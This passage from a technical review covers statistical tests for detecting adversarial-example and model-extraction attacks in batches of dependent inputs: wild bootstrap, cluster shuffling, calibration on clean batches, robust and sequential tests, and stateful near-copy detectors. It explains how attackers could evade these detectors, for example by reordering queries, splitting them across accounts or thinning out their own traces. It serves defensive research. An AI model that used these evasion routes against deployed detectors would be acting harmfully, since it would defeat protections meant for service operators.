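The guarantee of Chwialkowski and colleagues for the MMD has the following conditions:

- Each sample is a stationary sequence, so its joint distribution stays the same when the observation window moves along it.
- The dependence within each sample fades quickly. They measure it with a coefficient $\tau(r)$, roughly the average distance by which one would have to move the items at least $r$ places ahead to make them independent of the past. It must fall at least as fast as $r^{-6-\epsilon}$ for some positive $\epsilon$.
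- The two samples are independent of each other.
- The kernel is bounded, and a small change in an input changes the similarity by at most a proportional amount. The Gaussian kernel meets both requirements.
- The two sample sizes grow in a fixed proportion.
- The memory $l$ grows without limit, but more slowly than the sample size.

The distributions of the actual and reweighted statistics then converge to each other under the null hypothesis. One lemma for the general theory also assumes that $l$ grows more slowly than $n^{2/3}$, where $n$ is the sample size.

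These results apply to large samples. At a fixed batch size, the wild bootstrap has no exact guarantee like the one a permutation test gives for exchangeable data.

The two samples are not independent if an attacker takes source images from a public dataset and the defender's reference sample contains the same photographs. A wild bootstrap that uses two independent series of weights, one for each sample, cannot reproduce this dependence.

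### How well the simulations restored the level

Chwialkowski and colleagues ran three versions of the wild bootstrap, with $l=20$, on the simulated series for which the permutation test had given false alarms in 53% to 99.5% of trials. The rates below are again false-alarm rates at a nominal level of 5%.

| Samples compared | Separate weights, centred | Shared weights, centred | Shared weights, not centred |
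|---|---|---|---|
| IID and IID | 2.5% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| IID and Gibbs | 10.0% | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Gibbs and Gibbs | 11.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Sound and sound, 300 and 200 | 14.5% | – | – |
| Sound and sound, 600 and 400 | 12.0% | – | – |
| Sound and sound, 900 and 600 | 11.4% | – | – |

This is a large improvement, but only the version without centring has a rate close to 5% on the Gibbs samples. With 200 trials, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points if the true rate is 5%, so rates of 10% or more are not due to chance.

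The tests also kept useful power. Every version always detected a shift of 2.5 in the mean of one coordinate of the Gibbs samples. When the two sounds had different timbres, the test detected the difference in 60% of trials at the smallest sample size, 90% at the middle one and 99.5% at the largest.

Chwialkowski and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to centring. A calculation for a test of one coordinate's mean supports this and adds a second cause, a memory that is too short. The Gibbs chain has a true design effect of 15. The weights multiply its correlation at a distance of $k$ passes, $0.875^k$, by $0.951^k$, and the design effect falls to

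$$\frac{1+0.875\times0.951}{1-0.875\times0.951}\approx 10.9$$

Centring the weights further lowers the design effect implied by the reweighted values, to 9.8. The mean of 500 weights with $l=20$ has a variance of 0.077, and subtracting this mean reduces the expected product of two weights by about the same amount. A test with a threshold based on a design effect of 9.8 would raise false alarms 11% of the time, with either one or two Gibbs samples. The measured rates with centred weights are 10% to 11%.

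Without centring, the reweighted values also contain the actual difference between the sample means, multiplied by the mean weight. The threshold therefore rises when the actual statistic is large, which makes rejection harder. In the same calculation, this lowers the false-alarm rate to 6% for the Gibbs samples and 2.5% for IID samples. The measured rates are 5.2%, 6.0% and 1.2%. The good result without centring seems to come partly from two errors that offset each other, and they might not do so with a different chain or a different $l$.

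### Which batches suit the method

The wild bootstrap works best on a stream in which related inputs arrive close together, such as video frames or several uploads of one scene. Clean traffic can look like this, so the correction can prevent false alarms. The defender has to keep the inputs in order of arrival and avoid drawing a random subset from the queue.

Real traffic arrives at irregular intervals, so two neighbouring inputs may be a second or a day apart. The correlation between weights can be made to depend on the elapsed time $\Delta$ by replacing $1/l$ in the recursion with $\Delta/l$. Shao proved that the dependent wild bootstrap is consistent for the mean of an irregularly spaced series, but the 2014 guarantee for the MMD assumes regular spacing.

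Bursts can also violate the formal conditions. If every burst has exactly four images and the window always starts with a new burst, the third and fourth images come from the same burst but the fourth and fifth do not, so the sequence is not stationary. A random starting point makes it stationary, but where every future burst begins can then be worked out from past images, so the dependence never fades. Bursts of random length avoid both problems. These problems matter little in practice, because the variance calculation only needs the covariances to fade.

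Small batches are a bigger problem. A memory of 20 is very long for the batches of 50 that Zhou and colleagues used. The mean of 50 weights with this memory has a variance of 0.51, so centring removes about half of the variance that the reweighted values should have. On IID data, a test of a single feature would then reject about 17% of clean batches. A shorter memory reduces this error but fails to capture the dependence within long bursts.

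#### Shuffled clusters

If a batch contains clusters in random order, siblings are no more likely to be neighbours than any other two items. Centred weights then miss the clustering completely, whatever the value of $l$. Since they add up to zero,

$$0=\Big(\sum_i\tilde W_i\Big)^2=\sum_i\tilde W_i^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde W_i\tilde W_j$$

The product of weights at two different positions therefore averages $-1/(m-1)$ times the mean squared weight, which is slightly negative. Siblings at random positions have the same expected product, but the threshold would be correct only if their product were close to 1.

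Uncentred weights do slightly better. With $l=20$ and 500 items, the average correlation between the weights at two random positions is 0.075, so the reweighted values reflect 7.5% of the extra variance due to clustering.

#### Causes common to the whole batch

Centring also removes anything that all items share. Suppose a feature has the value $u_i+c$ for item $i$, where the $u_i$ are independent and $c$ is a random shift common to the batch. Then

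$$\sum_i\tilde W_i(u_i+c)=\sum_i\tilde W_i u_i$$

because the weights sum to zero. The reweighted values are the same as they would be without the shift. For the clean sessions with a tinted camera, where a permutation test on one feature rejects 42% of batches of 500, the wild bootstrap would thus do no better. No choice of $l$ can fix this. The data from one session contain only a single draw of the tint, which says nothing about how much tints vary between users.

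#### The attacker's influence on the threshold

The wild bootstrap estimates dependence from the batch under test, so an attacker can affect the threshold by choosing the order of his queries. If he sends near-copies one after another, the reweighted values spread out and the threshold rises, even if all clean traffic is IID. In the earlier example with clusters of four, full correction lowered the detection rate by up to 24 percentage points. Scattering the same images at random through the batch would help the attacker much less, because the weights would then reflect little of the clustering.

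### Weights that are nearly independent

Gao and colleagues set $l=0.2$ in their detector. They chose this value from a grid because it gave a suitable type I error on natural, unaltered images. At this setting, neighbouring weights have a correlation of $e^{-5}$, about 0.007. At $l=0.5$ the correlation is still low, at $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, and it falls to 0.018 for weights two places apart.

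For clusters in their original order, the part of the dependence that such weights reproduce is easy to calculate. Suppose a cluster has $s$ members and any two of them have correlation $r$. The design effect that the reweighted values reflect is, on average and before centring,

$$D^* = 1+\frac{2r}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s-1}(s-k)\,e^{-k/l}$$

The true design effect is the same expression with every exponential replaced by 1. The table covers clusters of four with $r=0.9$, for which the true value is 3.7, and gives false-alarm rates for an IID reference sample of the same size as the batch. The last column assumes a kernel that weights ten independent features equally. The figures leave out the effects of centring and of noise in the variance estimate, which would raise some of the rates for long memories.

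| Memory $l$ | Correlation of neighbouring weights | Share of extra variance reproduced | False alarms, one feature | False alarms, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.3% | 20% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 7% | 18% | 57% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 72% | 7% | 12% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 92% | 6% | 6% |

The permutation test has false-alarm rates of 20% and 65% in these two cases. Setting $l$ to 0.2 therefore corrects almost nothing, and setting it to 0.5 corrects little, even though the order of the items is ideal for the method.

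Nearly independent weights are still useful for IID data. *A kernel log-rank test of independence for right-censored data* (2019) states that, for IID data, independent random signs reproduce the limiting distribution of a degenerate V-statistic. *A general framework for the analysis of kernel-based tests* (2022) uses independent weights, centred separately within each of two samples. With $l=0.2$, the detector of Gao and colleagues is close to these methods. It should have roughly the right level on large IID samples, but the permutation test is exact there. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the work of Gao and colleagues, assumes IID samples and describes finding the threshold by permutation.

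Such a short memory could look adequate because $l$ was tuned on clean IID natural images. These images have no dependence for the weights to reproduce, so independent weights already give the right answer in large samples, and a longer memory only adds errors from centring and noise. This tuning therefore does not establish how long the memory should be for dependent batches. To choose $l$ for bursty traffic, a defender would need clean data with the same kind of bursts.

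In simulations, the wild bootstrap brought the type I error on adversarial sets back to normal. If dependence between images had caused the original excess, weights with $l=0.2$ would have left nearly all of it in place. Either those simulations used a different setting or the excess had another cause.

### Two formulas in one paper

The paper by Gao and colleagues contains two versions of the reweighted statistic. Their Proposition 1 states the guarantee for the formula in Equation 28, which follows the pattern of step 4 above: similarities within the reference sample get two weights from the $X$ series, similarities within the batch get two from the $Y$ series, and similarities across the samples get one of each. Algorithm 1, the printed recipe for the test, gives every kernel term one $X$-weight and one $Y$-weight. Apart from a scaling factor, it computes

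$$\sum_{i\neq j}W_i^X\,W_j^Y\,H_{ij},\qquad H_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)-k(x_i,y_j)-k(y_i,x_j)+k(y_i,y_j)$$

The two formulas have different variances, as an example with two pairs of items and independent weights shows. Because $H_{12}$ and $H_{21}$ are equal, a single shared series of weights gives $2W_1W_2H_{12}$, which has variance $4H_{12}^2$. Algorithm 1 gives $(W_1^XW_2^Y+W_2^XW_1^Y)\,H_{12}$, which has variance of only $2H_{12}^2$ because the two products in the bracket are uncorrelated.

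Equation 28 uses separate series but keeps this variance. When the similarities of items with themselves are left out, each feature contributes $\lambda_j(z_j^2-2)$ for large IID samples, where $z_j$ is normal with variance 2. This is the correct null distribution, with variance $8\lambda_j^2$ per feature. In Algorithm 1, each feature contributes $\lambda_j u_j v_j$, where $u_j$ and $v_j$ are independent normal variables with variance 2, so the variance per feature is $4\lambda_j^2$.

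The reweighted values from Algorithm 1 thus have half the correct variance, or 71% of the correct standard deviation. They are also symmetric around zero, while the true null distribution has a long upper tail. Both differences lower the threshold. On IID data, a test with a nominal level of 5% would raise false alarms about 11% of the time with one feature and 13% with ten equally weighted features.

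Dependence makes the difference larger. Siblings shift the expected value of the MMD estimate upwards, and correlated weights can reproduce that shift only if the two weights in a product come from the same series. In Algorithm 1, the $X$ and $Y$ weight series are independent, so the reweighted values average to zero for every $l$. In the example with ten features and clusters of four, the false-alarm rate would fall only from 65% to 49%, even if the weights had a long enough memory to reproduce all the covariances.

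Gao and colleagues report type I errors close to 5% for the wild bootstrap. Algorithm 1 as printed should have produced errors more than twice as high, so their experiments probably used another formula. Anyone reusing the released code should check which weights it gives to the similarities within each sample, and a new implementation should follow Equation 28.

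## Other ways to set a threshold when inputs are dependent

The wild bootstrap works only if related inputs arrive close together, and it cannot correct for a cause that all the inputs in a batch share. A defender who knows which inputs belong together can instead shuffle or thin whole clusters, and a defender with a stock of clean batches can set the threshold directly from them. Some other methods test a different null hypothesis, so they are useful only if that hypothesis matches what the defender wants to know.

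The example is again a batch of 500 inputs in 125 clusters of four, with a correlation of 0.9 between siblings and a reference sample of 500 unrelated clean inputs.

### Keeping clusters whole

The obvious fix for the permutation test is to shuffle whole clusters. *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) proves for survey data that this leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the type I error rate equals the nominal level apart from rounding.

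*Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) points out, however, that only clusters of the same size can be swapped. A reference sample of 500 unrelated images contains no clusters of four to swap with those in the batch. The defender needs a reference sample with the same structure, for example 125 clean scenes with four shots of each. The pool then contains 250 clusters, and every shuffle assigns 125 of them to each side. The test is exact if the clusters are independent of each other and a clean cluster in the batch has the same joint distribution as one in the reference sample.

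The number of clusters also limits how small the p-value can be. If a batch comes from only three photographs, and the defender compares it with three reference clusters, there are 20 possible splits and the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. The test therefore cannot reject at 0.05, however many versions of each photograph the batch contains.

A simpler method is thinning, in which the defender keeps only one randomly chosen input from each cluster. The remaining 125 inputs are independent, so an ordinary permutation test against the original reference sample is exact.

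The table gives the power of both methods for a two-sided test on the mean of one feature. For comparison, the second and third columns repeat the earlier figures for independent inputs and for the clustered batch with a corrected threshold.

| Shift | 500 independent inputs | Clustered batch, threshold from the true variance | Shuffling whole clusters | One input per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
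| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 35% | 18% | 13% | 17% |
| 0.20 | 89% | 54% | 38% | 52% |
| 0.30 | over 99% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Thinning discards three quarters of the batch but lowers the detection rate by at most two percentage points compared with the ideal threshold, because the full batch was equivalent to only about 135 independent inputs and thinning keeps 125. The loss is much larger when siblings are only weakly correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, the ideal threshold would detect a shift of 0.20 in 84% of batches, while thinning would detect it in 52%.

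Shuffling whole clusters does worse here because the reference sample is now clustered too. A larger reference sample, with 500 clean clusters instead of 125, raises the detection rate at a shift of 0.20 from 38% to 55%.

Thinning can also remove most of the attack from the batch. Suppose a black-box attacker sends 400 queries about one photograph, and the other 100 inputs in the batch are unrelated and clean. Thinning reduces the attack from 80% of the batch to one input in 101, which no test of the whole batch will detect.

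Keeping one input per cluster can also bias the batch when clusters differ in size. If people take more photos of their pets than of their furniture, the thinned batch gives furniture more weight than it has in ordinary traffic, so it no longer follows $P$, even without an attack.

To use either method, the defender needs to know which inputs belong to the same cluster. Accounts and upload sessions may reveal this; otherwise, the defender has to search for similar inputs. Mistakes in that search bring back some of the false alarms. If the search splits every cluster of four into two pairs, thinning keeps two inputs from each cluster, and the false-alarm rate is 12%, which is lower than the 20% of an ordinary permutation test but still more than double the nominal level. The search should also treat the reference sample and the batch alike, since removing similar images from only one would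 create a difference between them.

Neither method helps if every input in the batch shares a cause, such as the tint of one user's camera, because the whole batch is then a single cluster. But if the defender has trusted pictures from the same camera, both samples share the tint, and an ordinary shuffle between them is exact. With several cameras, the defender would shuffle separately within each one. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) covers data with more than one grouping, such as cameras and days. Its basic procedure needs blocks of equal size. For unequal blocks, it shuffles only within each combination of groups, which allows the members of a combination to share any effect.

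### Calibrating on whole clean batches

A defender with a long record of clean traffic can avoid modelling the dependence altogether. The record has to consist of whole batches, collected in the same way as the incoming ones:

1. Fix a reference sample.
2. Compute the test statistic for each of $K$ past clean batches against this reference sample, which gives $S_1,\dots,S_K$.
3. Compute the same statistic $S$ for the incoming batch.
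4. Calculate the p-value as in a permutation test, with the past scores in place of the shuffled values, and reject if it is at most 0.05.

This works for any dependence within a batch, as long as the past batches and a new clean batch are exchangeable as whole batches. The rank argument for the permutation test then applies to their $K+1$ scores. A level of 0.05 requires at least 19 past clean batches. With exactly 19, the test rejects only if the new batch scores higher than all of them.

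Calibrating the threshold on other users' sessions automatically accounts for clusters, bursts and camera tints. In the earlier example of tinted cameras, a permutation test rejected 42% of clean sessions with 500 pictures. Calibration lowers this to 5%. But at a shift of 0.20, the detection rate is only 25%, compared with 89% for independent inputs, because the tints have a standard deviation of 0.14 and an attack has to stand out against them.

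An attacker cannot change this threshold by reordering queries, unlike the wild bootstrap's, because the incoming batch is not used to set it. However, the recorded batches may not represent future traffic, since traffic changes over time and batches from the same afternoon may resemble each other more than they resemble next month's. The false-alarm guarantee is also an average over all users. Suppose 90% of users send 500 unrelated images, and the other 10% send clusters of 20 with a correlation of 0.9. A common threshold on one feature can have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% overall while flagging about 41% of the clean batches from the second group and only 1% of those from the first. The defender could avoid this by setting separate thresholds for different kinds of users, if there are enough clean batches from each kind.

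### A detector for language-model traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) uses an MMD test calibrated on clean traffic to detect attacks in which someone sends a language model many queries and uses the answers to train a copy. The individual queries look ordinary, so the detector compares a window of 1,500 queries with past clean queries. It turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the query's meaning, and then computes the MMD between sets of embeddings.

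The experiments covered 14 pairs of attack queries and normal queries, from four families of extraction attacks. The attack queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts wrapped in templates, and text derived from Wikipedia. Most of the normal queries came from standard language datasets, such as film reviews and news articles. The normal queries for the medical attack came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

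For each pair, Liu and colleagues set aside 80% of the normal queries for calibration and 20% for testing. They drew two clean batches from the calibration queries and computed the MMD between them, repeated this 1,000 times, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting values. They scored each incoming window by its average squared MMD from 20 clean reference batches. The results below are averages over all 14 pairs and three random seeds.

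| Share of attack queries in the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The best competitor at a share of 5%, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, flagged 70.5% of attacks but also 14.2% of clean windows. These figures are averages, and detection varied widely between attacks. At a share of 5%, the MMD detector found every attack that used templates, but only 4% of the attacks that used Wikipedia text on two of the datasets. Detection also required large windows. On five of the pairs, reducing the window from 1,500 queries to 100 lowered detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 1.2%.

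A threshold at the 95th percentile should give a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but the measured rate is only 0.3%, mostly because the threshold was calibrated on one statistic and applied to another. Each calibration score uses one pair of batches, whereas the score of an incoming window is an average over 20 reference batches. Averaging removes most of the noise from the reference batches. For IID queries, it reduces the standard deviation of the score to about 54% of that of a single comparison, which should lower the false-alarm rate to between 0.1% and 1%, depending on how many features the kernel uses. When Liu and colleagues used one reference batch instead of 20, the rate was 5.3%. Using the same statistic for calibration and testing would produce more false alarms but also more detections.

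#### Missing user sessions

The clean batches do not appear to preserve user sessions. Liu and colleagues describe them as samples of individual queries from a pool and mention no step that keeps one person's queries together. This sampling breaks up any dependence among the original queries. The 0.3% figure therefore applies to windows of unrelated queries, although the paper also proposes using the detector on windows from a single account.

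The difference could be large. People tend to ask about a few subjects, so two queries from the same person resemble each other more than two from different people. Let $\rho$ be this extra similarity as a fraction of the spread of clean queries. The extra similarity raises the expected squared MMD of a single-user window by $\rho$ times the spread, however long the window is. With ten equally weighted features and 1,500 queries, the threshold is about 0.0011 times the spread, so a $\rho$ of 0.0011 would be enough for the detector to flag about 44% of clean users. For real users, $\rho$ is probably larger. The method can handle this, but only if the calibration batches are whole sessions from real users.

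#### Attack queries in the clean record

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens if the supposedly clean reference record contains attack queries. With 1% contamination, the detection rate for windows with a 5% share of attack queries dropped from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of clean windows, and with 10%, 93.9%. These rates are close to the 59.7% and 90.0% detection rates for windows with 5% and 10% attack queries when the reference is clean, which makes sense because the MMD between a clean sample and a contaminated one is the same whichever is the reference. At 10% contamination, the detector missed every window with a 10% share of attack queries, because these now matched the reference.

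### Tolerating a fixed number of bad inputs

Some tests keep their level even if an adversary replaces a limited number of inputs with anything at all. Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, construct such a test from an ordinary permutation test. The user chooses a number $b$, the most replacements the test should tolerate across both samples. The test then rejects if

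$$T_0 > q + 2b\Delta$$

where $T_0$ is the actual statistic, $q$ is the usual permutation threshold, and $\Delta$ is the most that one replacement can change the statistic. For the (unsquared, biased) MMD with a non-negative kernel that never exceeds 1, $\Delta$ is at most $\sqrt2/\min(n,m)$.

The factor of 2 is there because replacements can affect both sides of the comparison. Let $\tilde T_0$ and $\tilde q$ be the values that the defender would have computed from the original data. With at most $b$ replacements, $T_0$ is at most $b\Delta$ above $\tilde T_0$. Every shuffled value also moves by at most $b\Delta$, so $q$ is at most $b\Delta$ below $\tilde q$. If the test rejects, then

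$$\tilde T_0 \ge T_0-b\Delta > q+b\Delta \ge \tilde q$$

A rejection is therefore possible only if the ordinary test would have rejected on the original data. If those data were exchangeable, the ordinary test would reject with probability at most $\alpha$.

The proof allows any replacements, including copies of other inputs, so the test can handle a few clean clusters. If a batch contains ten clusters of four and is otherwise independent, the defender can count three siblings in each cluster as replacements and set $b=30$. The batch with 125 clusters would need $b=375$, which is too large because, with 500 inputs in each sample, the test cannot reject anything once $b$ reaches 250. At that point $2b\Delta$ equals $\sqrt2$, and the MMD with such a kernel can never exceed this value.

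Even a small tolerance raises the threshold substantially. With a spread of 0.5 and ten equally weighted features, the ordinary threshold for 500 inputs in each sample is about 0.06. Setting $b=50$ adds 0.28, which brings it to about 0.34. The ordinary test would easily detect a fully adversarial batch whose distribution lies at an MMD of 0.3 from the clean one, but the test with this tolerance would usually miss it. Schrab and Kim prove that no test with the same tolerance can reduce the MMD needed for reliable detection by more than a constant factor. They also show that a tolerance of the order of $\sqrt n$ does not slow the rate at which this MMD shrinks as the samples grow, but constant factors matter a great deal in a batch of 500.

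For a defender, the more basic difficulty is that the null hypothesis now includes every batch that would be clean apart from $b$ inputs, so when $b=50$ the test is designed not to reject a batch of 50 adversarial images and 450 clean ones. Adding $c$ adversarial inputs can raise the MMD by at most $c\Delta$, while the threshold contains $2b\Delta$. The test is therefore unlikely to reject until the attacker has inserted roughly $2b$ inputs, even if these are as far from clean data as the kernel allows.

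Schrab and Kim's experiments show the difference in aims. They replaced a growing number of items in one sample, using samples of 2,000 draws from a normal distribution and samples of 1,000 film reviews. The ordinary MMD test soon rejected every time, which they count as a failure. The corrected test's rejection rate stayed below 5% up to the chosen tolerance and rose quickly to 100% some way beyond it. The ordinary test's behaviour would be better for someone looking for adversarial inputs.

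The correction makes more sense for known imperfections, such as a few damaged files in each batch or a reference sample that an attacker may have slightly contaminated. It does not suit a small change to every input, such as a camera tint, because a $b$ large enough to cover the whole batch would not be useful. A null hypothesis that allows the distribution to differ slightly from $P$ would fit that case better. Liu and Briol (2025) study this kind of hypothesis in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, for tests that compare data with a model.

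### Betting against exchangeability

A permutation test, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents as a test of exchangeability, uses a batch of fixed size. A defender who runs it at level 0.05 on 100 independent clean batches should expect about five false alarms. Sequential tests instead process a stream one input at a time and can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

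Many of these methods work like a betting game. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) describes a player who starts with a capital of 1, bets on successive events and can never go bankrupt. If the stream is exchangeable, the bets are fair and the player's expected capital stays at 1. The probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality. A defender can therefore watch the capital continuously and raise an alarm when it reaches 20.

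Useful bets are surprisingly hard to find. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves that no fair game of this kind can make money against exchangeability if the player sees every observation in full. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) explains that the player can get around this by deliberately looking at less information, or by playing many games at once and counting only the lowest capital among them. According to *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023), an existing method that plays many games suits only data with a few possible values, which excludes images. Pairwise betting instead limits the player's information by revealing observations two at a time.

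Conformal tests also limit what the player sees. *Betting on Moments* (2026) describes their two components, a measure of how strange each observation looks and a rule for betting on the results. For each new input, the defender computes the share of inputs so far that look at least as strange, breaking ties at random. If the stream is exchangeable, these shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The player bets on the next share by choosing a non-negative function $f$ that averages to 1 over that interval, then multiplies the capital by the value of $f$ at the observed share.

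For example, let $f$ be 1.5 for shares below one half and 0.5 for the others. On an exchangeable stream, each input is equally likely to raise the capital by 50% or lower it by 50%. If an attack makes inputs look strange, so that 80% of the shares fall below one half, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of $0.8\ln1.5+0.2\ln0.5\approx0.19$ per input. The capital then reaches 20 after about 16 inputs.

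A stream of adversarial examples made from independent photographs is exchangeable, so a test of exchangeability that starts in the middle of the attack can't detect it. The defender has to put clean reference inputs first. Detection also gets harder during a long attack, because adversarial inputs make up a growing share of the history and new ones differ less from it.

These tests do not solve the problem of dependent clean traffic, because a burst of benign near-copies also breaks exchangeability and can increase the capital just as an attack can. The defender can instead treat each session as a single observation. The strangeness measure could be the session's MMD from a fixed reference sample, and the test would then assume only that whole clean sessions are exchangeable, as calibration on clean batches does. This limits false alarms over the entire monitoring period, but it allows only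 one bet per session. With the function above, eight sessions in a row would have to be stranger than average before the capital passed 20.

### Near-copies as the signal

Stateful detectors turn the problem around. They keep a history of queries and search it for the near-copies that a black-box attack produces.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first detector of this kind in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It passes each account's recent queries through a neural network trained to place similar images close together, and stores the outputs. When a new query arrives, the detector computes its average distance to the 50 nearest stored queries and raises an alarm if that distance is below a threshold. After an alarm, it clears the history, and the operator can close the account.

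They tested two attacks on CIFAR-10. NES, which estimates the classifier's gradient from nearby queries, caused an average of 6,377 alarms in 325,200 queries. The Boundary Attack, which moves along the border between two classes, caused 288 alarms in 14,720 queries. Both attacks caused one alarm for every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can raise an alarm, so it caught these attacks almost as often as its design allows. An attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

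*Blacklight* (2020) criticises this design for flagging only a small proportion of an attack's queries, which could let a persistent attacker with many accounts succeed. Blacklight compares short fingerprints of each image with a database that covers all accounts, and *AdvQDet* (2024) notes that this protects it against attackers who spread their queries across accounts.

A stateful detector misses attacks that involve no preliminary queries. If an attacker develops adversarial examples on a different model and submits each of them once, the detector has no near-copies to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their detector with other defences.

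There is also a trade-off with false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse a simple detector that divides the space of images into cells and flags a query if it falls into the same cell as an earlier one. Let $A$ be the probability that a perturbed copy of an image at the centre of a cell stays in that cell. If the false-positive rate is $\alpha_{\mathrm{fp}}$, their argument limits the detection rate for a single query to

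$$1-(1-A)(1-\alpha_{\mathrm{fp}}) = A+(1-A)\,\alpha_{\mathrm{fp}}$$

Larger perturbations make $A$ smaller, and the defender can compensate only by accepting more false positives. In experiments with Blacklight and another detector, Hooda and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their image collections. An attack usually needs many queries, so missing a single one matters less than it might seem.

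#### False alarms on honest near-copies

Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if these arrived in random order. Images in random order are unrelated to one another, so the 0.1% is a poor guide to how often the threshold would flag images from a security camera that sends nearly identical frames all day.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested such traffic by mixing queries from five black-box attacks with 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 stills from camera footage. The table shows averages over the attacks.

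| Detector | CIFAR-10: detection | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: detection | ImageNet: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase detector of Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false positives with default settings were camera stills. Tuning removed these false positives but also lost a third or more of the detections. The absolute rates call for some caution because the paper defines the false-positive rate both as the share of clean queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are clean.

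The detector of Lee and colleagues first collects similar queries into sequences, then examines how the classifier's output changes over each sequence. It takes the probability that the classifier assigns to the class predicted for the first query and follows this probability through the later queries. An attack tries to push it down step by step, so successive values should be correlated. The Ljung-Box test combines these correlations into

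$$Q=N(N+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{N-k}$$

where $N$ is the length of the sequence, $h$ is the number of time lags and $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ places apart. A large $Q$ is evidence of an attack.

This method separates two kinds of dependence that an MMD test cannot distinguish: images that merely look alike and images whose classifications follow a trend. It assumes that the classifier's probabilities for similar clean images are independent over time. That is true for copies of one image with fresh random noise, but questionable for video, where the probability of "car" may rise steadily as a car drives towards the camera, even without an attack. The detector raised no false alarms in a separate test with 100 sequences of successive camera stills and 100 of noisy copies. This is encouraging for those cameras, but results could differ for faster or smoother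 footage.

#### Combining near-copy search with a batch test

A defender could combine near-copy search with a batch test by running a stateful detector on the full batch, using the clusters it finds to thin the batch, and running an MMD test on what remains. The stateful detector would catch the 400 queries about one photograph that thinning hides, and the MMD test could catch adversarial examples that each come from a different photograph. If each has a false-alarm rate of at most 2.5% per batch, the combined rate is at most 5%. In the running example, the stricter level lowers the thinned test's power from 52% to 40% at a shift of 0.20. The defender would have to set the stateful detector's threshold using clean batches that keep their ordinary bursts, since a threshold based on unrelated images would again flag near-copies from honest users.

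## Three batch detectors and what they assume about independence

The test statistic and the threshold both affect how much clusters distort a batch test. Near-copies raise an MMD estimate, but they lower the main statistic of USAD, a newer detector, and can make it miss an attack. Published detection rates provide little evidence about either effect because the experimenters drew nearly all their batches at random from large pools of adversarial examples.

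### SAMMD

Gao and colleagues call their 2021 detector SAMMD, short for semantic-aware MMD. Its kernel multiplies two similarities:

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\beta)\,s(x,y)+\beta\big]\,q(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on pixels, and $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on semantic features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, keeps a small pixel-only term, $\beta q$, in the kernel, so the MMD is zero only if $P=Q$.

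Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and two photographs of trucks have a pixel similarity of 0.8 and a feature similarity of 0.9. Their kernel value is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.73. If an attacker alters one truck so that the network classifies it as a frog, the pixel similarity hardly changes, but the feature similarity may drop to 0.1. The kernel value is then (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.15. A kernel on pixels alone would give about 0.8 in both cases.

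Gao and colleagues chose the layer by measuring the MMD between clean and adversarial images at five layers of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The late layers best separated the two kinds of image, and the second-to-last layer did so with fewer dimensions than the convolutional layer before it.

#### Training the kernel

The detector tunes $\beta$ and the two bandwidths to maximise the estimated squared MMD over its estimated standard deviation. Let $H_{ij}$ be the combination of four similarities that the MMD estimate averages over pairs, and let $R_i=\frac1n\sum_j H_{ij}$ be its average for item $i$. The variance estimate is

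$$\hat\sigma^2 = 4\left[\frac1n\sum_i R_i^2-\Big(\frac1n\sum_i R_i\Big)^2\right]+\lambda$$

This is four times the variance of the $R_i$, plus a tiny constant $\lambda$ that prevents division by zero. It contains no covariances between different items, so the training stage assumes independence.

Splitting the data into training and test parts keeps the kernel from fitting chance features of the test items, but it requires more data. The experiments trained the kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images and drew the test batches from the remaining images. Detecting an attack in a batch of 500 therefore took 1,000 adversarial images. A defender with a single batch of 500 would have to divide it between training and testing.

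#### Detection rates

Gao and colleagues' curves show that, with 500 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, SAMMD detected each of the six attacks more often than the rival tests did. It also had the highest detection rates at other budgets from 6/255 to 20/255, with smaller sets, and with mixtures of clean and adversarial images.

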